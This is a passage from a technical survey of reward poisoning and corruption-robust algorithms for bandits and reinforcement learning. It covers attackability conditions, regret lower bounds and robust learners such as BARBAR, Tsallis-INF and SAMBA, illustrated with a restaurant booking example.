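In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) extend the program for linear bandits to reinforcement learning. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which each state-action pair has d features. The mean reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in these features, so Q-values are too. Environments with a separate table entry for each state-action pair are a special case.

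Let φ(s, a) be the features of action a in state s, θₕ the true reward weights at step h, and θ′ₕ the attacker's false weights. Q′ is the Q-value under the false weights, and π(s) is the target action in state s. The program is to choose false weights for all steps so as to

maximise ε, subject to

1. Q′(s, π(s)) ≥ ε + Q′(s, a) for every other action a
2. φ(s, π(s))·θ′ₕ = φ(s, π(s))·θₕ
3. ‖θ′ₕ‖ ≤ √d

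The first two constraints apply at every step to every state the learner could reach at that step by following the target policy. As before, the first makes the target action best, the second means that the attacker doesn't have to change the reward when the learner takes that action, and the third limits the size of the false rewards. The attacker can choose the rewards in other states more freely, because a learner that follows the target policy never reaches them. The target policy is attackable if and only if ε* is positive.

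The proof has the same structure as the one for linear bandits. If ε* is positive, a no-regret learner rarely departs from the target policy, and the attacker corrupts feedback only when it does. If ε* is not positive, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that a successful cheap attack on LSVI-UCB would produce false weights that contradict the value of ε*. LSVI-UCB estimates Q-values by regression and adds a bonus, much as LinUCB does for rewards. The proof is harder than for bandits because an error in the estimated values at one step carries over to the step before, so the argument has to work backwards from the end of the episode.

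The paper describes LSVI-UCB as a standard learner, but the proof uses a modified version whose regularisation grows over time to keep the estimated weights short enough for the third constraint. The modified algorithm is still a no-regret learner, but its proven regret bound is of order T^(3/4), whereas the best algorithms reach √T.

With one step per episode, the program reduces to the test for linear bandits. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also report that the program gives ε* = −0.1 for a two-step environment that Rangi and colleagues constructed to show that reward changes can fail. The result depends on how the program limits the false rewards. In the booking example, the length limit would permit a reward of −0.7 for the click, so the program would classify the target as attackable. If rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, the Thai page would trail by at least 0.6, and the target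 would be unattackable.

The match with Zhang and colleagues' results is weaker. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace the length limit with a cap on each change and derive a margin of

ε* = 2 × (cap − threshold)/(1 + γ)

where the threshold is the third one in the table above. But the attack behind that threshold also changes the target action's reward, which the program's second constraint forbids. In the chain, the formula gives a positive margin for any cap above 0.132, whereas an attacker who leaves the target action's reward alone needs about 0.40.

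For an attacker who doesn't know the environment, they propose a two-stage attack like the one for linear bandits, with total corruption of order T^(3/4) under several further assumptions. The bound also includes a factor of d^(3/2)H^(5/2)S, where S is the number of states. With ten features, ten steps and 20 states, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the total corruption from changing every reward by 1 only after about 10¹⁷ episodes. The attack may need much less corruption than that, but the bound doesn't establish this for any practical number of episodes.

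### How well does the test predict real attacks?

Few practical environments are exactly linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make an environment approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks and a small grid world called FrozenLake. In one of the control tasks, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot should learn to run forwards, but the attacker wants it to run backwards. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions that the program classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust, then attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

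Each attack was judged by two tests. The corruption test fitted a straight line to the total corruption over the first 500 steps and checked whether the later total stayed below that line. The behaviour test checked whether the learner did what the attacker wanted, such as running backwards on average. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the result matched the program's prediction.

| Task | Attackable: cost | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: cost | Robust: behaviour |
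|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but the attacker still got the behaviour it wanted in 7% to 12% of the cases classified as robust. The test for total corruption is also fairly lenient, because corruption that keeps growing in proportion to T passes as long as it grows more slowly than at the start.

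A larger problem is that the same task could be classified either way, depending on the training run. Half-Cheetah doesn't change between runs, so the classification describes the learned features rather than the task. The learned versions become more alike as training progresses, and the researchers stopped training early and adjusted settings by hand to get enough of each kind. Some of the robust versions may therefore be poor approximations of the task. The paper concludes that the program "accurately predicts attack success in the original environments", but also warns that the theory may give no guarantee in those environments.

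The definition of success is strict as well. The learner has to follow the target policy in every state that the policy visits, so the policy is unattackable if the attack fails in even one of them. But an attacker who wants a robot to run backwards probably doesn't care about the exact angle of each joint. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues offer an extension in which the attacker accepts several actions in each state, but all the acceptable policies must visit the same states. Otherwise, the program has to be solved separately for each policy. A negative result for one policy is therefore weak evidence that an attacker couldn't produce similar behaviour in another way.

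Errors in the program's inputs can change its answer. In tests on random linear environments with 20 states and five actions, noise in the reward weights rarely changed the classification when ε* was more than 0.1 away from zero. When ε* was closer to zero, accuracy fell from 94% at a noise level of 0.05 to 60% at 0.2, not much better than guessing. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the classification. Noise in the features often did, even at low levels, and in the control tasks neural networks have to approximate the features.

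## How much must any learner lose to a given corruption budget?

Even a learner that is built to resist corruption and knows the budget C in advance must lose on the order of C to a weak adversary and KC to a strong one, where K is the number of arms. A learner that doesn't know C can lose far more against a strong adversary.

### Why some loss of order C is unavoidable

Suppose restaurant A always earns 1 and restaurant B always earns 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. In each of the first C rounds, a weak adversary records 0 for both. This uses 1 unit of the corruption budget per round, so a budget of C lasts C rounds. Lykouris and colleagues point out that in these rounds the learner can do no better than guess, so it loses C/2 on average. Knowing C doesn't help, because the recorded rewards contain no information about which restaurant is better.

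The loss is the same when the gap is smaller. With a gap of 0.1, the adversary needs only 0.1 of corruption per round to hide the difference, so it can hide it for 10C rounds. The learner guesses wrong in half of those rounds and loses 0.1 each time, which again totals C/2. Adding restaurants also makes little difference. If only one of ten is good, a learner that guesses misses it 90% of the time and loses 0.9C.

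This example applies only to clean regret, because the two restaurants have identical records while the adversary is hiding the difference. Lykouris and colleagues prove a separate theorem on observed regret for learners whose regret on honest two-armed problems is at most of order log T/Δ. For any powers p < q between 0 and 1, there is a corruption level C between T^p and T^q at which such a learner can suffer observed regret of order C, with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows.

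The proof works by finding a long stretch in which the learner hardly explores:

1. Suppose A's mean is 0.4 and B's is 0.5. On honest data, the learner shows A only on the order of log T times.
2. Divide the rounds into blocks, each twice as long as all the rounds before it. There are also on the order of log T blocks, so in at least one of them the average number of showings of A stays below a fixed limit, however large T is. Let n be the round in which this block starts.
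3. Now suppose A's true mean is 0.6, and the adversary makes it look like 0.4 until round n, then stops. A is the better restaurant throughout the block, but the learner shows it so rarely that it may not notice.
4. According to the corrupted record, the learner gained about 0.1n by showing B before round n, then lost about 0.2n during the block. That leaves an observed regret of about 0.1n, and the budget is also in proportion to n.

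The theorem describes growth rates and implies little about realistic horizons. With UCB's bound of 8 ln T/Δ² showings, the fixed limit in step 2 is at least 880, and the proof's lower bound on the probability is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The theorem also needs the assumption about honest regret. EXP3's observed regret stays at order √T whatever the adversary does, so EXP3 loses less than C on this measure when the budget is well above √T. Lykouris and colleagues extend a slightly weaker result to learners with somewhat higher honest regret, but only below order log² T.

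### Why a strong adversary can cause K times the loss

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang and colleagues prove that a strong adversary can force a loss of order KC on any learner, where K is the number of options and C is the corruption budget. Suppose one of ten restaurants always earns 1 and the others always earn 0. Whenever the learner shows the good restaurant, the adversary records a 0. With a budget of 1,000, the adversary can do this 1,000 times, so the learner can't rule out any restaurant until it has shown that restaurant more than 1,000 times.

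After 5,000 rounds, at least five restaurants have been shown at most 1,000 times each. If the good restaurant is one of these, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost at least 4,000 bookings. In general, the loss is about (K/2 − 1) × C.

Against a learner that chooses at random, a weak adversary has to cancel the good restaurant's reward in every round, so its budget runs out after 1,000 rounds and the learner loses at most 1,000 bookings in that time. The strong adversary uses its budget only when the site shows the good restaurant. A learner with no information shows it about once in ten rounds, so the same budget lasts about ten times as long.

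Even without corruption, the learner loses some reward while finding out which arm is best. Wang and colleagues combine this loss with the loss from corruption into a lower bound of order Σ ln T/Δ + KC, where the sum runs over the inferior arms. With the gaps least favourable to the learner, the bound becomes √(KT) + KC.

In a linear bandit, the number of features d takes the place of K. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) constructs a problem with d arms in which any learner loses on the order of dC with probability at least one half, even if it knows C. Each rating also carries information about other restaurants, so a site with thousands of restaurants but only ten features faces an unavoidable loss of order 10C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun,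 2026) gives d√T + dC as the best achievable rate for linear bandits.

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order dC for generalized linear bandits, in which a curve converts the weighted sum of features into, for example, a click probability. The upper bound for their algorithm is larger by a factor that grows as the flattest part of the curve gets flatter, which happens when click probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The unavoidable loss from corruption could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

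The dC bound applies when the adversary can concentrate its changes in a few rounds. If its change in each round must stay below the same small cap, the best achievable corruption term falls to about √d × C, according to results cited in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). With 100 features, that is a tenth of dC.

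### The trade-off between low regret and robustness

A learner with low regret rarely chooses arms that look inferior, so a strong adversary needs only a small corruption budget to falsify their rewards. Adapting a proof by Bogunovic and colleagues, He and colleagues compare two sites that the learner can't tell apart. Rewards on both sites are constant.

| | A's reward | B's true reward | What the learner records for B |
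|---|---|---|---|
| Honest site | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Attacked site | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the learner's average regret on the honest site is at most R. Each showing of B costs 0.125, so the learner shows B at most 8R times on average. A count that averages 8R can exceed 16R at most half the time, so with probability at least one half the learner shows B no more than 16R times.
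2. On the attacked site, the attacker lowers B's reward from 0.375 to 0.125 whenever the learner shows B. The learner receives the same rewards as on the honest site and makes the same choices.
3. Each change costs 0.25, so a budget of 4R covers all 16R showings.
4. B is actually the better restaurant, so the learner loses 0.125 in each of the remaining T − 16R rounds.

If R is 1,000 over a million rounds, a budget of 4,000 causes regret of at least 123,000 (0.125 × 984,000) with probability at least one half. Bogunovic and colleagues prove a version of this result for learners whose honest regret stays below R with high probability. If that probability is 99%, then on some problem a budget of 2R makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to T, also with probability 99%.

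With more arms, the attack can need a smaller budget. Suppose the honest site has ten inferior restaurants instead of one. The 8R showings are then spread over all ten, so at least one restaurant gets no more than a tenth of them. If that restaurant is the best one on the attacked site, the budget falls from 4R to 0.4R. For linear bandits with d features, He and colleagues conclude that a budget of order R/d is enough. The lowest possible honest regret in that setting is of order d√T, so a learner that achieves it can fail at a budget of order √T, regardless of d.

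The argument shows that every such learner fails on some site, but not that it fails on every site. It also requires an arm that the learner rarely tries. Bogunovic and colleagues describe an exception, in which the arms' features vary so much from round to round that the learner's ordinary choices keep testing every feature. A simple learner that doesn't know C then loses only about C log T more than it would without an attack, although the loss grows as the variation shrinks.

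A weak adversary needs a large corruption budget to use this attack against a learner that randomises well, because it has to lower B's reward in almost every round. Over a million rounds, the total corruption is about 250,000. Against a deterministic learner such as UCB, whose choices are predictable, the trade-off is the same for both adversaries.

### What this means for regret bounds

Many papers state guarantees in the form T^a + C^b, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues use the trade-off to show which exponents are possible. Without an attack, this bound allows regret of order T^a, so some attack with a budget of the same order can force regret of order T. The guarantee has to cover that attack as well. Setting C = T^a makes the second term T^(ab), which must be at least of order T, so

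b ≥ 1/a

The table shows the bound with the smallest permitted b over a million rounds.

| a | Smallest b | Bound for C = 100 | Bound for C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | 11,000 | 41,600 |
| 3/4 | 4/3 | 32,100 | 41,600 |

With a = 1/2, the bound for C = 1,000 is useless, since a learner can't lose more than a million bookings in a million rounds. Raising the honest regret from order 1,000 to order 10,000 brings the bound down to 41,600.

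By the same reasoning, a guarantee of the form T^a × C^b, for C of at least 1, must have b of at least 1/a − 1, which permits C√T or √C × T^(2/3). It also follows that if the learner doesn't know C, no guarantee against a strong adversary can combine a power of log T with a fixed power of C, because a budget of only a power of log T would already force regret of order T.

Wang and colleagues describe the C² term as tight, but this applies only to bounds that pair it with √T, so a learner doesn't have to lose C². For C = 300, √T + C² is 91,000, while He and colleagues show that a learner can keep its regret at order d√T, or about 2,000 for two features, for every budget up to √T. The loss can therefore stay almost flat until the budget reaches the learner's limit, then jump to order T.

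### When honest rewards follow no fixed pattern

Yang and colleagues study a strong attacker in adversarial bandits, where even the honest rewards needn't come from fixed distributions. They consider learners that ignore the possibility of an attack and have regret of order √T on every two-armed problem. For any s between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order

T^(1/2 + 2s)

can force regret of order T^(1 − s) with high probability. As s approaches zero, the budget approaches √T and the regret approaches T. With s = 0.05 and a million rounds, these formulas give a budget of about 4,000 and a regret of about 500,000, ignoring constants.

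For EXP3, one of these learners, the argument with two sites gives a figure that includes the constants. EXP3's regret bound is about 4,080 for two arms and a million rounds, so a corruption budget of 16,300 is enough to force a regret of about 117,000 with probability at least one half.

If the learner knows the budget, Yang and colleagues can protect it by modifying EXP3, whose weighted estimates magnify false rewards for rarely chosen arms. Their algorithm keeps a reference probability q for each arm, starting at 1. When it chooses an arm whose current probability p is below q, it adds a bonus to the reward:

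bonus = min{C × (1 − p/q), 1}

It then lowers q to p, or by a fraction 1/C if that reduction is smaller. Suppose C is 1,000, q is 0.2 and p has fallen to 0.1999. The bonus is 1,000 × 0.0005, or 0.5, and q becomes 0.1999. If p had fallen to 0.1, the formula would give 500, so the algorithm would add the maximum of 1 and lower q only to 0.1998. It would then add further bonuses the next times it chose the arm.

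An arm that is losing favour thus gets extra credit in case false rewards caused its decline. Yang and colleagues prove that the bonuses are large enough to prevent the algorithm from underestimating any arm's total reward on average. The bonuses themselves add up to at most order KC log T, which leads to a regret of order

√(KT ln K) + KC ln T

For two arms, a million rounds and C = 1,000, this upper bound is about 29,000, ignoring constants. It matches the lower bound of √(KT) + KC up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound also applies here because its proof includes problems with constant rewards.

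Yang and colleagues left open whether a learner that expects an attack also needs to know the budget. The trade-off suggests that it does if it must also perform well when there is no attack. If the learner's regret without an attack is R, an attacker with a budget of order R can defeat it. When R grows more slowly than T, so does that budget, so no learner with such regret can withstand every budget that grows more slowly than T.

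### What knowing the budget changes

In an example with ten restaurants, one has a mean of 0.8 and nine have a mean of 0.5, and the learner plays a million rounds with C = 1,000. The figures below ignore the constants in front of each term, such as the 8 in UCB's bound and the factor of roughly one half in the lower bounds for C and KC. Without corruption, the learner would then lose 9 × 13.8/0.3, or about 414.

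| | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knows C | 414 + C, about 1,400 | 414 + KC, about 10,400 |
| Learner doesn't know C and has honest regret of order log T, or log² T against the weak adversary | 1,400 to 6,700 | Up to 300,000 |

Against a weak adversary, not knowing C increases regret by at most a logarithmic factor. The upper figure of 6,700 comes from guarantees for randomised learners, cited by Wang and colleagues, that have ln² T in place of ln T. Against a strong adversary, the budget of 1,000 exceeds the honest regret of 414, so the learner may show an inferior restaurant in nearly every round. The ignored constants affect the exact budget at which a learner fails, but UCB fails well below 1,000. In the earlier two-restaurant example, erasing A's bookings took a budget of only about 88.

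A learner that knows C still faces the trade-off, but it can calculate how much honest regret it must accept. With ten restaurants, the two-site argument gives a budget of 4R/9, so a learner that has to withstand a budget of 1,000 must accept an R of at least 2,250 on some honest site, even if no attack ever comes.

A learner that doesn't know the corruption budget C can guess it and prepare for that amount. According to He and colleagues, its regret is then of order d√T plus d times the guess, if the true budget is no larger than the guess. With ten features and a million rounds, a guess of 1,000 gives regret of about 20,000 and a guess of 10,000 gives about 110,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the guess is too low, the only guarantee left is that regret can't grow faster than T.

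## Which learners withstand an adversary that cannot see their current choice?

Against an adversary that cannot see its current choice, a learner doesn't have to rely on a single guess of the corruption budget C. It can prepare for many budgets at once, or discard old data so regularly that false feedback never matters for long. Without knowing C, the best of these learners lose only on the order of C more than they would without an attack, ignoring logarithmic factors. But some of the constants are so large that the guarantees mean little in a run of a million rounds.

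### Layers that learn at different speeds

Arm elimination drops a restaurant when its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Lykouris and colleagues first consider a learner that is given C and widens each interval by C/n, the most that corruption can shift an average of n ratings. This works, but the wider intervals delay elimination even if nobody attacks. With C = 1,000 and a gap of 0.3, the site shows restaurant B about 9,400 times before dropping it, and loses about 2,800 bookings.

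To avoid this, the learner runs two copies of arm elimination, one fast and one slow. In each round, it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary must choose its corruption before this draw, so on average at most one unit of its budget reaches the slow copy's data, and the slow copy needs only slightly wider confidence intervals. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

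The slow copy may take a long time to correct a mistake. In the two-restaurant example, a budget of about 250 is enough to make the fast copy drop A. The slow copy needs about 1,340 ratings of each restaurant before it can drop B, and it gets only one round in 250, so this takes about 670,000 rounds. By then the site has lost about 200,000 bookings.

If the learner doesn't know C, it runs about log₂ T copies, or layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). For a million rounds, that means 20 layers. Against a budget of 250, layer 8 gets one round in 256 and sees about one unit of corruption. An arm that any layer drops also disappears from all the faster layers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

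Σ (KC ln(KT/δ) + ln T)/Δ × ln(KT/δ)

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. This bound multiplies C by the number of arms, by 1/Δ and by two logarithms, whereas the lower bound is only of order C.

### BARBAR: keep every arm and discard old data

Gupta and colleagues replace the layers with a single algorithm, BARBAR, whose name stands for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides the run into epochs and keeps an estimated gap for each arm, starting at 1. Each epoch m has four steps:

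1. Plan λ/(estimated gap)² showings of each arm, where λ = 1024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T). The epoch's length is the sum of these numbers.
2. In each round, draw an arm with probability proportional to its planned showings.
3. At the end of the epoch, divide each arm's recorded reward by its planned showings. Then subtract 1/16 of the arm's old estimated gap from this average, and take the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best reward.
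4. Set each arm's new estimated gap to the cautious estimate minus the arm's average, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger. Discard the epoch's ratings.

The table shows these steps for A and B, with mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000,000. The example uses uncorrupted feedback and leaves out random variation.

| Epoch | Rounds | Showings of A | Showings of B | B's estimated gap afterwards |
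|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,900 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 71,800 | 35,900 | 35,900 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 267,700 | 143,500 | 124,200 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 685,100 | 574,100 | 110,900 | Run ends first |

Over a million rounds with no attack, BARBAR shows B about 273,000 times and loses about 82,000 bookings. Tossing a coin each round would lose 150,000, and the bound on UCB's loss is 368. The theorem guarantees that BARBAR's loss grows slowly with T and in proportion to C, but not that it is small after a million rounds. A site would want a much smaller constant than 1024, but the proof would no longer cover that version.

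Erasing about 354 bookings makes ordinary arm elimination drop A forever, but BARBAR is much harder to fool. An adversary could use about 14,000 units of corruption to erase all of A's bookings in the first epoch, and the second epoch would be the same as without the attack, because no estimated gap can fall below 0.5 at that point. If the adversary used another 57,000 units on the second epoch, A would still get about 22% of the rounds in the third.

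Old corruption fades because each average uses ratings from one epoch only. A false rating can still have an indirect effect, since it changes an estimated gap, which determines how many ratings the arm gets in the next epoch and how accurate its next average is. Gupta and colleagues show that at most an eighth of the error passes from one epoch to the next. An error of 0.4 therefore contributes at most 0.05 to the next epoch's error and about 0.006 to the one after. Epochs grow roughly fourfold, so the loss from an old error halves each time, and the total stays in proportion to the corruption that caused it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

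KC + Σ (ln T/Δ) × ln((K/δ) ln T)

The factor K reflects a loss that BARBAR can actually suffer. Suppose one arm always earns 1 and the rest earn 0, and the adversary erases the good arm's rewards for one whole epoch. All the arms now look alike, so BARBAR pulls each one as often as it would normally pull the leader. This makes the next epoch about K times its normal length, and the learner spends most of it on bad arms.

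*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes this factor by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Its algorithm, BARBAT, gives any spare rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. That arm may be the wrong one, but making an arm with gap Δ win an epoch of N rounds requires corruption of order ΔN. The next epoch is only four to five times as long, so the resulting loss is also of order ΔN. BARBAT's regret is of order C + Σ ln² T/Δ, and the algorithm doesn't require T as an input. Its constants are still large, and by the same calculation as for BARBAR, it would lose about 41,000 bookings in the honest two-restaurant example.

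Gupta and colleagues show that a much simpler defence works when all the corruption comes in an opening stretch of unknown length. The learner restarts arm elimination from scratch at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on.

### Tsallis-INF: one rule for honest and hostile rewards

Elimination algorithms are designed for steady rewards, with protection against corruption added. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, instead start from a family of algorithms that includes EXP3 and makes no assumptions about the rewards. They wanted a learner with regret of order √(KT) on any rewards and of order log T on steady ones, without advance information about which kind it would receive.

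Like EXP3, Tsallis-INF keeps an estimated total loss L for each arm and divides each observed loss by the probability of choosing that arm. In round t, it then sets each arm's probability to

4/(η(L − x))², with η = 2/√t

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the rewards are steady, an arm with gap Δ falls about Δt behind the best arm. Its probability is then about 1/(Δ²t), and adding this up over all rounds gives ln T/Δ² showings, the same order as UCB. For B, that is about 150 showings in a million rounds.

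The published bound for the two restaurants is about 292 on honest data, which is below UCB's 368. Whatever the rewards are, the observed regret stays below about 5,660. In between, corruption adds a term that grows only with the square root of C, as the following argument shows. Let N be the expected number of showings of B and c a constant. The proof combines two inequalities:

observed regret ≤ c√(N ln T)

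observed regret ≥ ΔN − 2C

The upper limit comes from the algorithm and holds for any rewards. The lower limit holds because each showing of B really costs Δ, and corruption can hide at most 2C of the total. Together they limit N to order ln T/Δ² + C/Δ. Putting this back into the upper limit gives an observed regret of order

ln T/Δ + √(C ln T/Δ)

With the published constants, the limit on observed regret is about 1,410 for a corruption budget of 1,000 and about 4,330 for a budget of 10,000, so increasing the budget tenfold only roughly triples the limit.

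*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightens this result. In its bound, which Ito restates, the logarithm under the square root shrinks as C grows. For the two restaurants and a budget of 10,000, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to about 3.4, which halves the corruption term. Zimmert and Seldin's proof also assumes a single best arm. They suspected that this assumption was unnecessary, and Ito reports a later analysis that does without it.

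In Zimmert and Seldin's experiments, Tsallis-INF did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and clearly better than UCB and EXP3 when mean losses stayed fixed at around 0.5. They also tested rewards whose means change over time while the gaps between arms stay fixed. In some of these environments, the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to T, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

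### SAMBA: small steps and no stored averages

Tsallis-INF has to solve an equation for x in every round. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, study a simpler method called SAMBA, which Walton and Denisov had designed for honest rewards. SAMBA stores only the current probability of each arm. It calls the most probable arm the leader and uses a fixed step size α to update the probabilities:

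- If it draws another arm and receives reward R, it multiplies that arm's probability by 1 + αR.
- If it draws the leader and receives reward R, it lowers the probability p of every other arm by αp²R/(leader's probability).
- The leader gets whatever probability remains.

Suppose A leads with probability 0.9, B has probability 0.1, α is 0.05 and the gap Δ is 0.3. A booking at B raises B's probability to 0.105, and a booking at A lowers it to about 0.0994. Bookings at A are much more frequent, so B's probability falls on average by αp²Δ, or 0.00015, per round. A false reward affects later rounds only by changing these probabilities. Liu, Wang and Fang show that when the best arm leads, the effect of a large corruption of size c wears off in at most about 4c/Δ rounds on average. For a false reward of 1, that is about 13 rounds.

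They state a regret bound of order K ln T/Δ + C/Δ and call it asymptotically optimal. That description treats the gap as a constant, since the lower bound has C where theirs has C/Δ. The step size also has to satisfy

α < Δ/(best mean − Δ)

The learner doesn't know Δ, so it can't check this condition. For A and B, any step below 0.6 is safe, but if B's mean were 0.79, the step would have to be below about 0.013. The part of the bound that doesn't depend on corruption is K ln T/(αΔ). For small gaps, α has to shrink along with Δ, so this term grows like 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ.

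In simulations, SAMBA usually had the lowest regret. The table shows average regret over 100,000 rounds when the adversary used a budget of 3,000 in one block, starting a quarter of the way through the run. The mirror descent method belongs to the same family as Tsallis-INF.

| Algorithm | 6 arms | 10 arms | 30 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 630 | 1,055 | 3,534 |
| Fast and slow elimination | 1,474 | 3,520 | 12,661 |
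| BARBAR | 2,011 | 3,599 | 10,696 |
| Mirror descent | 2,038 | 3,323 | 10,189 |

These results come from fixed schedules of corruption rather than an adversary that reacts to the learner. With six arms, SAMBA lost only 630, although an adversary with a budget of 3,000 can force a loss of at least about 1,500 in the worst case. The BARBAR in the table can't be the published version, because with ten arms and δ = 0.05 the published constants would make the first epoch longer than the whole run. The published version would therefore choose at random throughout and lose more than 40,000.

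SAMBA was also much faster, taking 2.3 seconds per run compared with 1,733 for mirror descent. Mirror descent took about 17 milliseconds per round to compute probabilities for nine arms. Zimmert and Seldin report that a standard numerical method solves their equation in very few steps, so the slowness is probably due more to the implementation than to the algorithm.

### When the learner sees every reward

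Under full information, the learner doesn't need to show B to find out how good it is, so log T can disappear from the bound. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, prove this for decreasing Hedge, a version of Hedge whose step size shrinks as √(ln K/t). In each round, it gives every arm a weight of

exp(−current step size × total loss so far)

This learner's clean regret is of order ln K/Δ + C for any number of rounds, and it doesn't need to know the gap Δ or the budget C. A learner that knows the gap can use a fixed step of Δ/2, which gives an explicit bound of 4 ln K/Δ + 4C. In the two-restaurant example, this bound is about 9 bookings plus 4C.

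The algorithm becomes much less robust with one small change, which is to multiply each old weight by exp(−current step size × latest loss) instead of recomputing the weights from total losses. The two rules are identical when the step size is fixed. But if the step size shrinks a hundredfold between round 1 and round 10,000, the multiplying rule gives a loss from round 1 a hundred times the influence of a loss from round 10,000.

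Suppose B is really worse than A by 0.3, but for the first 100 rounds the adversary makes B look better by 1. Under decreasing Hedge, A catches up when the honest evidence outweighs the false evidence, around round 433. Under the multiplying rule, later evidence counts for less, and A doesn't catch up until around round 1,680. A learner that showed B until A caught up would lose about 500 bookings under the multiplying rule and about 130 under decreasing Hedge. Amir and colleagues prove that the multiplying rule can lose on the order of C/Δ, and they see the same difference in simulations.

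### Is the loss of order C or of order √C?

Ito analyses decreasing Hedge with a slightly larger step size and finds that the regret is of order

ln K/Δ + √(C ln K/Δ)

with a matching lower bound. Amir and colleagues' bound is also tight, yet it grows in proportion to C. The two results are compatible because Ito measures observed regret and Amir and colleagues measure clean regret.

An adversary with a budget of 1,000 can shrink A's apparent advantage over B from 0.3 to 0.014 for about 3,330 rounds. The learner cannot reliably detect so small a gap in that time. If the learner shows B in half of those rounds, it loses about 500 bookings, but the corrupted record shows a loss of only about 24. If the adversary spreads a larger budget C over more rounds, the true loss grows like C, while the recorded loss grows only like √C.

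Ito's bound is stronger because it implies the other. Converting observed regret to clean regret adds at most 2C, and √(C ln K/Δ) is never more than the average of C and ln K/Δ, so the resulting bound on clean regret is of order ln K/Δ + C. A bound on clean regret with a term of order C doesn't imply a bound on observed regret with √C. The same conversion applies to Tsallis-INF, so its guarantee on clean regret for a booking site troubled by fake reviews also grows in proportion to C.

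The table compares the bounds. The last column applies them to the earlier example with ten restaurants, one with a mean of 0.8 and nine with 0.5, over a million rounds and with a budget of 1,000. It ignores constants, which are very large for BARBAR and BARBAT.

| Learner | Feedback | Order of the bound | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination (Lykouris and colleagues) | Bandit | Σ (KC ln T + ln T)/Δ × ln T | Observed or clean | Over 1 million |
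| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Bandit | KC + Σ ln² T/Δ | Clean | 15,700 |
| BARBAT (Hu and Chen) | Bandit | C + Σ ln² T/Δ | Clean | 6,700 |
| Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin) | Bandit | Σ ln T/Δ + √(C Σ ln T/Δ) | Observed | 1,060 |
| Tsallis-INF, converted | Bandit | Σ ln T/Δ + C | Clean | 1,400 |
| SAMBA (Liu, Wang and Fang) | Bandit | K ln T/Δ + C/Δ | Clean | 3,800 |
| Decreasing Hedge (Ito) | Full | ln K/Δ + √(C ln K/Δ) | Observed | 95 |
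| Decreasing Hedge (Amir and colleagues) | Full | ln K/Δ + C | Clean | 1,010 |

### Linear bandits and reinforcement learning

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) turns the idea of layers into a general reduction. It starts with a base algorithm that works well when given a limit on the corruption. The reduction runs copies of this algorithm with different limits, divides the rounds among them at random and compares their rewards to find copies whose limit was too low. The resulting learner doesn't need C as an input.

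The reduction requires a suitable base algorithm and an adversary that commits before the learner draws a copy. A strong adversary could wait until the learner draws the copy it wants to mislead. The trade-off between honest regret and robustness rules out the same guarantee against such an adversary.

The general reduction gives a weak bound for linear bandits whose available arms change from round to round. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026) report in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* that the bound is of order d^4.5 √T + d⁴C for d features. With ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, this is about 42 million, far more than a site could lose. Earlier work by Hanna and colleagues lowered the bound to d√T + d^1.5 C, or about 42,000, when the sets of available arms are drawn independently from one distribution. They replaced the changing sets with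 a single fixed set of average choices.

Buyukkalayci and colleagues extend the improved bound to sets that depend on the previous round, as long as this dependence fades quickly. Their learner waits to use each reward until the current set depends only weakly on the set that produced that reward. They tested the method on choosing sensors to track a vehicle, where it eventually did better than LinUCB, but the experiments didn't include corruption.

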